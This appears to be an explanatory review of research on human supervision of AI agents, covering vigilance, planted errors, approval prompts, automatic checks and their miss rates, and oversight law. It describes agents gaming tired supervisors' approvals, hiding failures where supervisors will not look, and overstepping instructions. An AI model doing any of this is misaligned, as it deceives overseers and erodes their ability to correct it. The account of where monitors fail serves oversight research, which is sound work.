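Mackworth's volunteers recovered fully after half an hour's rest, but alternating half an hour of watching with half an hour of rest requires two people for every job. Much shorter breaks may be enough. Klein and Feltmate describe an early experiment in which people watched a kind of clock for double jumps while also responding to flashes of light. Without breaks, they detected fewer jumps as time went on and responded to the lights more slowly. When they stopped for 30 seconds every five minutes, both declines were much smaller. Such breaks take up about 9% of the working time, and an AI agent can wait during them.

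Telling people to pay attention is easier, but it seems to do little. According to Klein and Feltmate, Mackworth found that feedback or a striking interruption could reduce or eliminate the decline in attention, while urging people to be especially attentive had no effect. The telephone call that revived his volunteers' attention also told them to try harder, but the interruption may have mattered more than the message.

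How often professionals need a break is less clear. *Rostering in Air Traffic Control*, a review, found contradictory evidence on how long people can work without one, possibly because the studies covered different kinds of work. *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer* reports that people reading mammograms mostly improved as they went on. A break every five minutes makes sense for someone watching a live run, but it could interrupt a code reviewer who has just worked out how the program fits together.

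Mitchell and colleagues also suggest rotating people between tasks and sharing long watches among several people. The drawback of rotation, compared with breaks, is that the person taking over doesn't know what the agent has done so far. Changing over after the agent finishes a batch of invoices should cause less trouble than changing over partway through. There is no evidence for any of this from people supervising agents.

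The evidence for feedback is more detailed, but mixed. Robison, Flores and Rudd (2026), in *Periodic performance feedback and cognitive ability interactively mitigate the vigilance decrement*, had students watch a stream of characters, about one a second, and press a key for each zero but not for a D or a backward D. One character in six was a zero. After every 90 characters, all the students paused for ten seconds, and half of them saw an accuracy score for those 90.

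In an 18-minute version with 99 students, sensitivity (d′) fell much less in the group that got feedback (d_z = −0.40) than in the group that didn't (d_z = −1.09). Here, d_z is the average change divided by the standard deviation of the individual changes. Both groups had the same pauses, so rest can't explain the difference.

Robison and colleagues then ran a third, similar experiment with 281 students at a more selective university, and feedback made no difference. When they combined data from their experiments, they found that feedback had mainly helped people who scored lower on reasoning tests. That may explain the different results, but they looked for this pattern only after seeing the third experiment's results. So a manager can't count on feedback to help a team of skilled programmers.

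Feedback also requires someone to know the right answers, and a supervisor who wrongly approves a command may never find out. Harmful actions are so rare that a batch of 90 might contain one or none, which makes a score for the batch meaningless. More frequent feedback could do harm, since the meta-analysis of rare targets found that people became more reluctant to report anything when they were told after every decision whether they were right.

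The closest test with agents is the experiment on silent defects. Participants did much better after seeing how their earlier solutions had performed, though practice may also have helped. The feedback showed them what kind of mistake they had missed, which is more useful than a percentage.

### Planted errors

Planted errors avoid the problem of not knowing the right answer, because whoever plants an error knows where it is. Many airports, for example, use software that adds a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb to the image of a real passenger's bag. The screener then gets feedback on whether they spotted it. Screeners therefore see threats more often, and managers can measure each screener's hit rate. At many European airports, screeners whose hit rate is too low have to take extra training and pass a test before they go back to work.

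Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, studied an airport where screeners caught 88% of the fake threats inserted into X-ray images. They asked 51 screeners to judge 600 of these images, and about a third looked unrealistic. A gun might appear to pass through the heel of a shoe, or lie implausibly on top of a small purse. Images of loose items in a tray looked unrealistic 65% of the time, compared with only 8% for images of bags. Screeners who learn to recognise such flaws could score well without getting better at finding weapons, so the 88% may overstate their ability. It also can't show whether planted images help screeners catch real weapons, which are too rare to provide a comparison.

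There is still good reason to expect some benefit from planted errors. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* reports that when targets are rare, people look at fewer objects in each image and decide sooner that no target is present. Planted errors make targets less rare, so they should make people search for longer.

Planted faults should also make people readier to object. The reviewer described earlier, who has a d′ of 2 and minds misses and false alarms equally, catches only about one of the ten faults in 1,000 pieces of work. If a manager adds 100 planted faults, one piece in ten is faulty. If the reviewer adjusts to the new rate, their criterion drops from 2.3 to 1.1 and they catch four or five of the ten real faults. But they also wrongly reject about 18 good pieces, up from hardly any. Even ignoring the extra work that planted faults create,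 this is worthwhile only if a missed fault is at least about five times as bad as a false alarm.

Bainbridge thought it would be a mistake to make the computer fail more often to keep operators attentive, because they would stop trusting the system. She knew that artificially raising the signal rate was a common suggestion. Airports mostly avoid the problem of lost trust because a fake gun seems to belong to a passenger and gives the screener no reason to distrust the X-ray machine, but a planted bug makes the agent look worse than it is. In the example, a reviewer who didn't know about the planted faults would think the agent made mistakes ten times as often as it did, and might start redoing its work.

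Telling the reviewer about each planted fault right after their decision would limit the damage to trust. But it could lead a reviewer who finds a real fault to assume that it is another test, because 100 of the 110 faults in the example are planted.

A fake permission prompt, like the one in Anthropic's study, is safe to plant because approving it does no damage. A defect planted in finished code is riskier, because somebody has to remove it even if the reviewer misses it. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that a supervisor who misses a planted error could take a break, change tasks or be retrained. They also warn that employers could use the results to judge staff, and that people may work to improve their score instead of their supervision.

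The vendor's test shows that planted errors can measure how well people supervise agents, but it is unknown whether they also help people supervise better. In *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) want AI companies to test their reviewers this way and report the results to governments. They point out that American clinical laboratories already have to process samples whose results the regulator knows but the laboratory does not. They acknowledge that such tests probably overstate how many errors reviewers catch, because reviewers behave differently when they suspect a test.

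### Getting people to think before they approve

One remedy for reflexive approval is to ask for fewer, larger decisions. An agent could finish a unit of work, such as all the changes to the refund rules, and then present it as a whole. Claude Code's users reject plans far more often than single requests, which makes this idea attractive, though closer reading is only part of the reason. In Yan's experiment, people who faced ten decisions approved as much overreach as people who faced 18, but each decision still covered a single action, so the experiment didn't test larger decisions. Grouping also works only for actions that the user can undo. If the unit of work includes emailing customers, the emails will have been sent before anyone reviews it.

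Another approach is to give supervisors more information to base their decisions on. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent copies the raw invoice rows into report.csv, then asks permission to send that file to the auditor. The request itself looks fine, so to see the problem, the user has to remember the original restriction and know what went into the file.

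Hossain and colleagues had 80 volunteers make 12 decisions each, with one of four prompts. Half of the requests were unsafe.

| What the prompt contained | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| Also the exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| Also the user's original instruction and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
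| The same facts, with their combined effect stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

In the last prompt, users read that the agent had built the attachment from raw invoice rows and was about to send it to the auditor. Between the first prompt and the last, d′ rose from about 1.3 to 1.8, meaning people were better at telling safe requests from unsafe ones. The criterion c fell from 0.75 to 0.19, meaning they were also readier to refuse. Most of the improvement came from adding information. Stating the combined effect may also have helped, but with only 20 people per prompt, the difference in results between the last two prompts could be due to chance.

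Half the requests in the experiment were unsafe, so the volunteers had good reason to read closely. If the same percentages held for a programmer who answers 100 requests a day, one of them unsafe, the better prompt would take an extra 28 minutes a day. It would stop one more unsafe action about every three days, but the programmer would also wrongly refuse about six more safe requests each day. That might be worthwhile when an agent is paying suppliers, but not when it is editing a draft. People would probably also get used to the new prompt, and the experiment was too short to show how soon.

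Clearer presentation doesn't always help people make better decisions. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) tested a display that listed a task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster and felt more confident, but were not meaningfully more accurate.

Recording their own view first is meant to stop people from simply adopting the machine's answer. This is a cognitive forcing function, a technique that interrupts a decision so that people think about it. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces these techniques to medicine and aviation, where they include checklists and pauses to reconsider a diagnosis.

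Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos ran the best-known test with AI, described in *To Trust or to Think* (2021). They showed 199 people pictures of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient with the most carbohydrate. A simulated AI offered suggestions and identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. Some people saw its suggestions and explanations at once. Others had to either choose an answer, wait 30 seconds or click a button before they saw them.

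When the AI was wrong, people who saw its suggestion from the start followed it 64% of the time and picked the right ingredient only 8% of the time. With the three forcing designs, people followed it 48% of the time and were right 27% of the time. That is a clear improvement, but people with no AI were right 49% of the time on the same questions. The three designs worked about equally well, so the study doesn't show that recording a view first works better than making people wait.

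Over all the questions, forcing made almost no difference (57% right against 56%), which implies that people did about five percentage points worse when the AI was right. If an agent is wrong 1% of the time, a loss like that would outweigh the gain from the cases where it is wrong, unless missing an error is many times as bad as rejecting good work.

People also found the forcing designs more complex. They tended to like a design less if they had done better with it when the AI was wrong, but average liking hardly differed (3.6 against 3.8 out of 5). The benefits may not carry over to expert decisions. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study of 373 people judging psychiatric patients' risk of violence, in which three forcing designs did not reduce the AI's influence.

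I know of no comparable test with people who supervise agents, and a supervisor who wrote down a view of every command would redo much of the agent's work.

In a version that takes less work, the supervisor calculates by hand what one customer with a refund should owe, and only then looks at the agent's billing program. In the silent-defect experiment, that figure would have exposed the refund error, which many general checks could not.

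### Practice without the agent

Bainbridge's first suggestion for fading skill was to let operators control the plant by hand for a short period in each shift. If that was impractical, she thought the company had to provide a simulator. Operators can learn how a process generally behaves on a crude simulator, but they need a realistic and expensive one to practice fast and accurate reactions. Supervisors of agents seldom need fast reactions, so they might need only a copy of the billing program with an old bug put back.

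No simulator can include a fault that nobody has thought of, so Bainbridge wanted training to teach general strategies, using faults known to the trainer but not the trainee. She also thought it ironic to train operators to follow instructions and then rely on their intelligence. The airline pilots had rehearsed instrument failures without getting better at diagnosing them, which suggests that she was right to want variety in training.

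Research on baggage screening gives some support for regular practice as a remedy. According to *Expertise, Automation and Trust in X-Ray Screening of Cabin Baggage*, several studies have shown that screeners need recurrent computer-based training to keep their detection rates high, and international rules require it. Searching bags all day isn't enough to maintain the skill, perhaps because screeners rarely see a real threat. Reviewing an agent's mostly correct code may likewise not be enough to keep a supervisor good at finding errors.

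Mitchell and colleagues recommend that supervisors regularly do the work they supervise without AI, partly so that someone at the company still understands it. An afternoon a week would take 10% of their working time. The practice should include finding errors in unfamiliar code, which supervisors need to do well more than they need to type quickly. Managers would also have to check that people did the practice without AI, since many people in Shen and Tamkin's pilot study used AI after being told not to. Nobody has yet shown that such practice keeps people competent to supervise agents, or how much of it they need.

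### Replacing the person with an automatic check

A company can give the supervisor's job to a second AI model instead of trying to improve the supervisor. In Anthropic's study, 1,053 testers and an automatic check judged the same dangerous commands. Anthropic reports that the check blocked 800 commands that testers approved, while testers refused six that the check allowed.

| | Check blocked it | Check allowed it | Total |
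|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Using both would have stopped 943 commands (89.6%) instead of 937 (89.0%). If one action in 1,000 were dangerous, people would have to answer about 175,000 prompts for each dangerous command that they alone stopped.

The testers also did worse on the commands the check missed, refusing only 5% of them, compared with about 15% of those it blocked. If their mistakes had been unrelated to the check's, they would have caught about 16 of the 116 commands it missed, but they caught six. Some commands were apparently hard for both. More careful people would have caught more of what the check missed, but this pattern suggests they would have caught fewer than their overall catch rate would imply.

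Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions where users approved actions by hand, and in 2.4% of those that used the automatic check. This is weaker evidence than the experiment, because users chose which mode to work in and another AI model graded the harm.

An earlier test used actions that agents had really attempted. Anthropic collected 52 cases in which its own staff's agents had overstepped, and the check missed 17% of them, or about nine. With so few cases, the true rate could be from about 9% to 30%. The sample also leaves out any harmful action that nobody noticed. On 10,000 ordinary actions, the check wrongly blocked 0.4%. These rates give a d′ of about 3.6, twice that of the people in Yan's experiment, though the tasks were different.

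In most of the misses that Anthropic's engineers examined, the check had detected the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to. Users have an advantage here because they know what they meant. Anthropic accepts that the check is arguably a step backwards for someone who reviews every action carefully, which is consistent with its advice to review high-stakes changes by hand.

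That advice makes sense if people reviewing high-stakes changes behave differently from the company's testers, who approved six of every seven dangerous commands while clicking through long sessions. Someone who reviews three such changes a week, on a system they know and will have to repair, has time to read each one. But no study has measured how well people review changes under those conditions.

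Hossain and colleagues' system also included an automatic monitor, which detected 89% of 120 violations. When they used it to block actions, the share of unsafe effects that one agent carried out fell from 43% to 5%, and the agent completed slightly less of its legitimate work. The monitor gives a third verdict, "unknown", when it lacks evidence, which fits Bainbridge's advice that automatic systems should fail obviously.

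### Who notices when the check fails?

To catch rare faults, Bainbridge recommended alarms, and "if necessary even alarms on alarms". But a broken alarm is silent, as is a working alarm when there is no fault, so somebody still has to check that the last device in the chain is working. She argued that adding a display of the correct values doesn't solve the problem, because operators won't watch the display if the computer hardly ever fails.

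That person faces rarer errors than the supervisor did before. Suppose agents take 100,000 actions, 100 of them harmful, and the automatic check performs as it did in Anthropic's earlier test. There, a fast filter flagged any doubtful action, and a slower second stage cleared most of those. A person could review any of several sets of these actions.

| What the person reads | Actions | Harmful actions among them |
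|---|---|---|
| Everything, with no automatic check | 100,000 | 100 (one in 1,000) |
| What the check allowed | about 99,500 | 17 (one in about 5,900) |
| What the check blocked | about 480 | 83 (one in about 6) |
| What the filter flagged and the second stage cleared | about 8,100 | about 10 (one in about 780) |

Looking for the check's mistakes among the actions it allowed is harder than the original supervisor's job. Harmful actions are about one-sixth as common there, so the low-prevalence effect should be stronger, and the ones that remain may be the least obvious. If the check improves, they become even rarer. Reviewing the actions it blocked is much easier to do well, because about one in six is harmful, but that review can only correct false alarms.

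Reading only the last pile is a compromise, since it contains more than half of the harmful actions that got through but takes about 8% of the reading. That is still some 8,100 actions, and the estimate rests on only a few missed cases, but it shows that a company can choose which actions its people review instead of asking them to watch everything.

A company can also test the check by regularly giving it actions known to be harmful and raising an alarm if it allows them. Planted errors suit software better than people, since a program doesn't get tired or lose trust in its colleagues. Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for safety, did this for Anthropic with artificial attacks. The share of attacks the check missed fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic strengthened it. Pistillo and colleagues, who work at Apollo, note that OpenAI's automatic reviewer has been tested in a similar way,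 but that no company has published a comparable test of the people who review what the automatic monitors flag.

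## How much safety can rest on human supervision?

How far a company can rely on its supervisors depends on how many harmful actions reach them and how many it can afford to let through:

share the supervisor must catch = 1 − (harmful actions the company can tolerate ÷ harmful actions that reach the supervisor)

If a company's agents attempt 100 harmful actions a year and the company can tolerate five, its supervisors must catch 95%. No group in the experiments with agents came close to that rate. Hossain and colleagues' volunteers refused 76% of unsafe requests with the best prompt, Yan's participants refused 60%, and Anthropic's testers refused 14%.

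Other safeguards lower the requirement.

| What happens before the supervisor sees anything | Harmful actions left | Share the supervisor must catch |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100 | 95% |
| Limits on the agent block 80% | 20 | 75% |
| The same limits, and the agent attempts half as many | 10 | 50% |
| Limits block 90%, and the agent attempts half as many | 5 | 0% |

The table may overstate how well the supervisor performs, because the harmful actions that remain could be harder to spot. Anthropic's testers did worse on the commands that the automatic check missed. The table also gives every harm equal weight. If an agent attempts something ruinous once a year, and the company can survive only one such action a century, the supervisor has to catch 99% of the attempts. Nobody has shown that people can do this, so the disagreement is about what else should protect the company and what purpose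 the supervisor would then serve.

### The case for supporting supervisors

Mitchell and colleagues argue that overseeing agents degrades the overseer, and they want developers to give supervisors' needs as much weight as the agent's abilities. The evidence that supervising itself causes the decline is thin, but their best argument doesn't depend on it. Companies build agents to handle tasks that nobody has specified step by step, so nobody can list in advance everything an agent might do. Testing long sequences of actions also costs far more than testing single answers. Some errors will therefore first appear in real use, where somebody has to judge them. If a company needs that person, it makes sense to design the agent so that a person can follow what it does.

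This shows why a person should be able to step in, but not that the person will notice when to do so. A company could follow all of Mitchell and colleagues' advice and still have supervisors who catch only three-quarters of the harmful actions.

### How tired approvals could train the agent

Mitchell and colleagues' most original claim is that careless supervision today could make agents harder to supervise tomorrow. The process would have four steps.

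1. A supervisor who is tired, or has lost track of the work, approves plans quickly if they read well.
2. The developer counts those approvals as successes and uses them to train or evaluate the next version of the agent.
3. Training makes whatever earned approval more common, such as confident summaries and simplified plans that are easy to skim.
4. Supervisors find the new output even easier to approve, and the cycle starts again.

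This can happen without any developer intending it, whenever developers measure approval but want correct work that somebody has examined, and the two differ. Researchers call it reward hacking when a model learns to score well without doing what the score was meant to measure. Here the weak point in the scoring would be the human supervisor.

Suppose one plan in ten is flawed, and an agent can present its plans in two ways. A detailed presentation exposes weak points, so supervisors reject 80% of the flawed plans and 10% of the sound ones. A smooth presentation hides weak points, so supervisors reject only 20% of the flawed plans and 3% of the sound ones. Out of 100 plans, supervisors approve 83 with the detailed presentation and about 95 with the smooth one. Training the agent on approvals would therefore favour the smooth presentation, even though supervisors approve eight flawed plans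 with it instead of two.

This is a hypothesis. Mitchell and colleagues call it a potential loop, and nobody has observed the whole cycle. The first step has some support, since many people approve agents' requests without reading them closely. Part of the fourth does too, because in research that Mitchell and colleagues cite, people preferred and trusted AI models that agreed with them too readily. The second step is the least certain. Developers often train models on human feedback and track how often users disapprove, but it doesn't follow that they reward an agent each time a hurried programmer clicks "yes".

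A developer could test this idea by training one copy of an agent on approvals from rested supervisors and another on approvals from supervisors at the end of a long session. If the loop is real, new supervisors should miss more errors in the second agent's work, even when both agents make the same number of errors.

Mitchell and colleagues also describe a worse possibility. An agent that can predict what its supervisor won't inspect, for example because of fatigue, could choose plans, explanations or timing that hide its failures.

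### Three objections

Mitchell and colleagues answer three objections to their position, with varying success.

People may learn how far to trust agents, as they did with search engines, but Mitchell and colleagues doubt it. They argue that a search engine returns a page for the user to judge, while an agent asks the user to authorise actions in a plan already under way. They also cite reports of mental decline and the study of brain connectivity in essay writers, and argue that agents are changing faster than people can adjust.

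The comparison with search engines explains why supervising is harder, but people do learn hard things. The brain study didn't test supervision. The argument about speed is better, because what a programmer learned about last year's agent may no longer be true. A stronger reply would have been that people adapt when they find out about their mistakes, and supervisors rarely find out about theirs. Participants in the experiment with silent defects did better once they had seen how their earlier work performed. Without that feedback, supervisors may learn very little from years of experience.

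Clearer explanations and fuller logs cannot solve every problem with human supervision. Mitchell and colleagues partly agree that supervisors need only these tools, but say that people seldom read explanations closely, that explanations can be wrong, and that they can make people trust an agent more than they should. Better displays also cannot cure the fatigue of a long session or give supervisors knowledge they lack.

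Tools alone are not enough, since people approved about a quarter of the unsafe requests even with Hossain and colleagues' best prompt. But that prompt more than halved the share of unsafe requests people approved, one of the largest improvements anyone has measured in people supervising agents. There is no comparable evidence for breaks, rotation or regular practice, so a company with a limited budget has good reason to start with the tools.

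Mitchell and colleagues argue that nobody has shown that training agents to have the right aims will make supervision unnecessary, and that laws and safety frameworks require oversight now. They consider failures inevitable in a system flexible enough to serve people whose needs conflict. They also doubt that training on human preferences can fix the problem, since people prefer fluent and agreeable output even when it makes them less careful.

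Laws require oversight, but that doesn't show that oversight works. The point about conflicting needs is much better. The agent that deleted its user's shared branches was trying to help and had misunderstood the request. Better aims might have led it to ask first, but an agent can't work out from its aims alone which branches the user meant.

Mitchell and colleagues also note that developers are replacing some human feedback with feedback from other AI models, and take this as a further sign that people can't be relied on to correct these systems. But the change also weakens the feedback loop they describe, because a tired supervisor's approvals matter less if AI models do the rating. The exception is if those models learned their standards from the same tired people.

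### Rules that require a person

Mitchell and colleagues want to repair human oversight, but Green (2021) argues in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* that requiring it can do harm. Green studied 41 policy documents from around the world on government algorithms, such as those that predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by machine, 14 emphasise that officials keep their discretion, and seven require "meaningful" human involvement.

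Green thinks none of these approaches gives reliable protection. An agency can get round a ban on solely automated decisions by having someone rubber-stamp them. Officials with real discretion often use it badly. Police in London judged a facial recognition system's matches to be correct at three times the true rate. American judges frequently overrode recommendations to release defendants, and often treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score. None of the seven documents defines "meaningful" involvement. Some guidance doesn't count a person as a safeguard if they agree with the algorithm too often, but the rate of agreement is as unreliable a test here as it is for permission prompts.

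Green argues that requiring oversight that doesn't work makes a flawed system look acceptable. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court reviewed the sentence of a man named Loomis, whose judge had seen his score from COMPAS, a program that estimates the risk of reoffending. The court had doubts about the program's accuracy and fairness, but it allowed judges to use the score as long as they kept their discretion. It upheld the sentence because Loomis would have received the same one without the score. Green points out that this reasoning is contradictory, because the score is useless if it never changes a sentence, and if it does, it needs to be accurate and fair, which a judge's discretion cannot make it.

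Companies can contradict themselves in the same way when they defend agents, though each claim may be persuasive on its own. A manager might say that an agent is safe because a programmer approves every command, and also that it is worth its cost because programmers no longer have to read what it does.

Green's evidence applies only partly to agents. A supervisor can often check an agent's work by adding up an invoice or running a test, but nobody in a courtroom can check a program's prediction that a defendant will be arrested again. Human oversight has a mixed record even with government algorithms, and Green cites an evaluation in which child-welfare staff in Pennsylvania overrode many of a program's errors. Green also says that how much human oversight could improve is an open empirical question. The argument about legitimacy assumes that without the oversight rule an agency would have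 improved the algorithm or given it up, but the agency might have used the same algorithm with nobody checking.

Still, Green is right that agencies should have to show that the proposed oversight works before they adopt an algorithm. By that standard, a company would have to measure how many of an agent's errors its supervisors catch, and hardly any company has published such a figure.

### Who takes the blame

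Green also objects that oversight rules shift responsibility from the people who chose a system to the people who operate it. After police in Detroit arrested the wrong man because of a false facial recognition match, the suppliers and the police chief all blamed the investigators, although the chief admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time.

Green draws here on Elish's *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A "moral crumple zone" is a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, although they had little control over it. This protects the technology's reputation, much as a car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash.

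At Three Mile Island, operators shut off pumps that were cooling the reactor. Less than two weeks later, a newspaper headline blamed the accident primarily on human error. But the control room had no direct indicator of the water level in the steam generators, and the operators inferred it from the level in another tank, which was misleading. The plant's managers had also ignored repeated trouble with the filters that started the accident. Coverage of Air France 447 also focused on the pilots, though Airbus already knew that ice could block the airspeed probes on that model and was beginning to replace them.

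In 2018 a self-driving Uber car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Arizona. A safety driver sat at the wheel to take over in an emergency, a job of the kind Bainbridge had called humanly impossible, and video showed her glancing down just before the crash. The local police chief soon said that Uber was probably not at fault and that the driver might face charges. Investigators later reported that Uber's software had failed to recognise the pedestrian, and that the car's own automatic braking, which would probably have stopped it in time, was disabled whenever Uber's software was driving.

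Sometimes the manufacturer is blamed for an accident instead of the operator. In the 1980s a computerised radiation machine, the Therac-25, gave six patients massive overdoses, and its manufacturer was held responsible. Elish suggests this was because the accidents became public nearly two years after the first overdose, when investigators had already traced the fault to the software, and because the technicians had no way to see that anything was wrong. Operators are more likely to be blamed when an accident makes the news immediately and they had some sign of trouble.

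Both conditions are easy to meet with AI agents. If an agent deletes a customer's data, the damage may be obvious within the hour. The log will show which programmer approved the command, but not that a manager had doubled the number of agents the programmer supervised, or that the prompt looked like the previous 200.

Fear of blame may keep supervisors a little more alert, but it can't help them read half a million words in a morning. It may also lead them to reject anything doubtful, which protects them but makes the agent less useful. And if only supervisors are blamed, the people who design the agent and set the workload have less reason to change either.

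Elish's argument is about how the press and the public assign blame. Elish chose the cases to illustrate it, so they can't show how often people are blamed unfairly. They also don't show that supervision is useless, since an airline could have effective pilots and still blame them unfairly after a crash. Elish accepts that automation has made flying much safer overall.

### What European law asks of supervisors

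The best-known legal duty to supervise AI is in Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act. It covers only "high-risk" systems, a category that depends mainly on what the system is for. An agent that ranks job applicants could count as high-risk, but one that fixes a billing program normally would not.

According to the text that the European Commission publishes, developers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people assigned to the job must be able to:

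- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for faults and unexpected behaviour;
- stay aware of automation bias;
- interpret its output correctly;
- decide not to use it, or override or reverse what it produces;
- interrupt it with a "stop" button or something similar that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

When a system identifies people remotely from features such as their faces, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, though police, migration and border control may be exempt. Like any second check, this helps only to the extent that the two people don't make the same mistake, as they might if both relied on the same blurred photograph.

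The AI Act was new in naming automation bias, but it requires only that supervisors can stay aware of it. Being aware of the bias doesn't remove it. Green cites research in which it persisted after training, and even after explicit instructions to verify the system's output. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, argues that the Act puts too much of the duty on developers, although the bias also depends on the setting in which people use the systems. A developer can put a warning on the screen but can't stop a customer from giving one employee ten systems to watch. The analysis also says the duty will probably be hard to enforce, because an inspector can't easily tell whether a supervisor is aware of the bias.

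Article 14 avoids some of Green's criticism because it doesn't treat oversight as the only safeguard. It directs oversight particularly at risks that remain after a system has met the Act's other requirements. But it sets no minimum for how many errors supervisors must catch. A company could meet many of the article's requirements by providing a manual, a training course and a stop button, without finding out whether its supervisors notice errors.

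None of this applies yet. The whole Act was due to apply by August 2027, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended it in July, delayed the start to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as remote identification, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules. Systems already in use before those dates are exempt unless their design changes significantly, though those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. The amendment also weakened a general duty to train staff. Companies must still take measures to help employees who work with AI learn about it, but no longer have to ensure that they understand it well enough.

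### Control without constant watching

A person can control a system without watching it. *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, describes a future in which people and organisations stay in control of AI, and controlling it becomes a growing part of people's jobs. Narayanan goes further in slides published by the World Bank, predicting that most tasks will consist of specifying what AI should do and controlling it. He compares the change to the industrial revolution, which also redefined nearly all work.

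Narayanan and Kapoor look to a range of techniques besides watching the agent. In the billing example, a company might let the agent work only on a copy of the accounts, cap the refunds it can issue, and hold every email for an hour before it goes out. A person chooses these limits at their own pace before the agent starts. The limits work even if nobody stays alert, so neither the vigilance decrement nor approval fatigue can weaken them during a run.

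This is the most hopeful of the positions, and Bainbridge's argument is a weaker objection to it than to live watching. But her premise about knowledge still applies, because someone has to know how refunds work to choose a sensible cap on them. If most people's jobs become AI control, as predicted, fewer of them will have learned the work by doing it, so they may not be good at controlling the AI that does it.

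Others would rely on people even less. They think safety has to come mainly from the agent's own dispositions, meaning its trained tendencies to act within its instructions and to ask when unsure, or from limits set beforehand. Mitchell and colleagues reject relying mainly on dispositions in their reply about alignment. Setting limits beforehand has support from official bodies. Reid and colleagues cite the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, backed by more than 30 countries, which found that agents' failures are especially risky because people have fewer chances to intervene.

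People do sometimes intervene in time. In a 2026 case described in the *Incident Report* from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a human reviewer refused an unsanctioned change that an agent under test had proposed. AISI doesn't want to depend on such vigilance. It recommends that evaluators assume a capable agent may exceed its instructions, and that they limit in advance what it can do.

The ironies of automation give good reason to think that human supervision can provide only so much safety, and that it may get worse as agents improve, because errors become rarer and supervisors get less practice at catching them. A company that needs its supervisors to catch 99% of ruinous actions should therefore find a safeguard that works even when nobody is paying attention.

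But the weakness of supervisors is no evidence that agents' dispositions are any stronger. Somebody has to find out whether an agent is well behaved, and rare failures are hard to find in tests too. If an agent does nothing harmful in *n* representative trials, the harmful share could still plausibly be as high as:

upper limit (95% confidence) ≈ 3 ÷ *n*

After 3,000 clean trials, the agent could still take a harmful action as often as once in 1,000. To lower that upper limit to one in 100,000, the developer would need about 300,000 clean trials. Even then, the trials would have to resemble real work, and the agent would have to behave the same way when nobody was testing it. Developers can also misread the results. Bainbridge's first irony was that designers make errors too, and a company that relies on an agent's dispositions depends completely on the people who designed it.

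Limits on what an agent can do are easier to check than its dispositions, because an engineer can try a forbidden action and see whether the system blocks it. But people write these limits, often loosely. Some Claude Code users, for example, allowed any command run with Python.

Even a well-designed limit can stop only the mistakes that someone anticipated. An agent with a $500 cap on each refund can still issue 1,000 mistaken refunds of $212 without exceeding the cap. A second cap, on the daily total, would limit the loss. Without one, the loss continues until someone who understands refunds checks the accounts.
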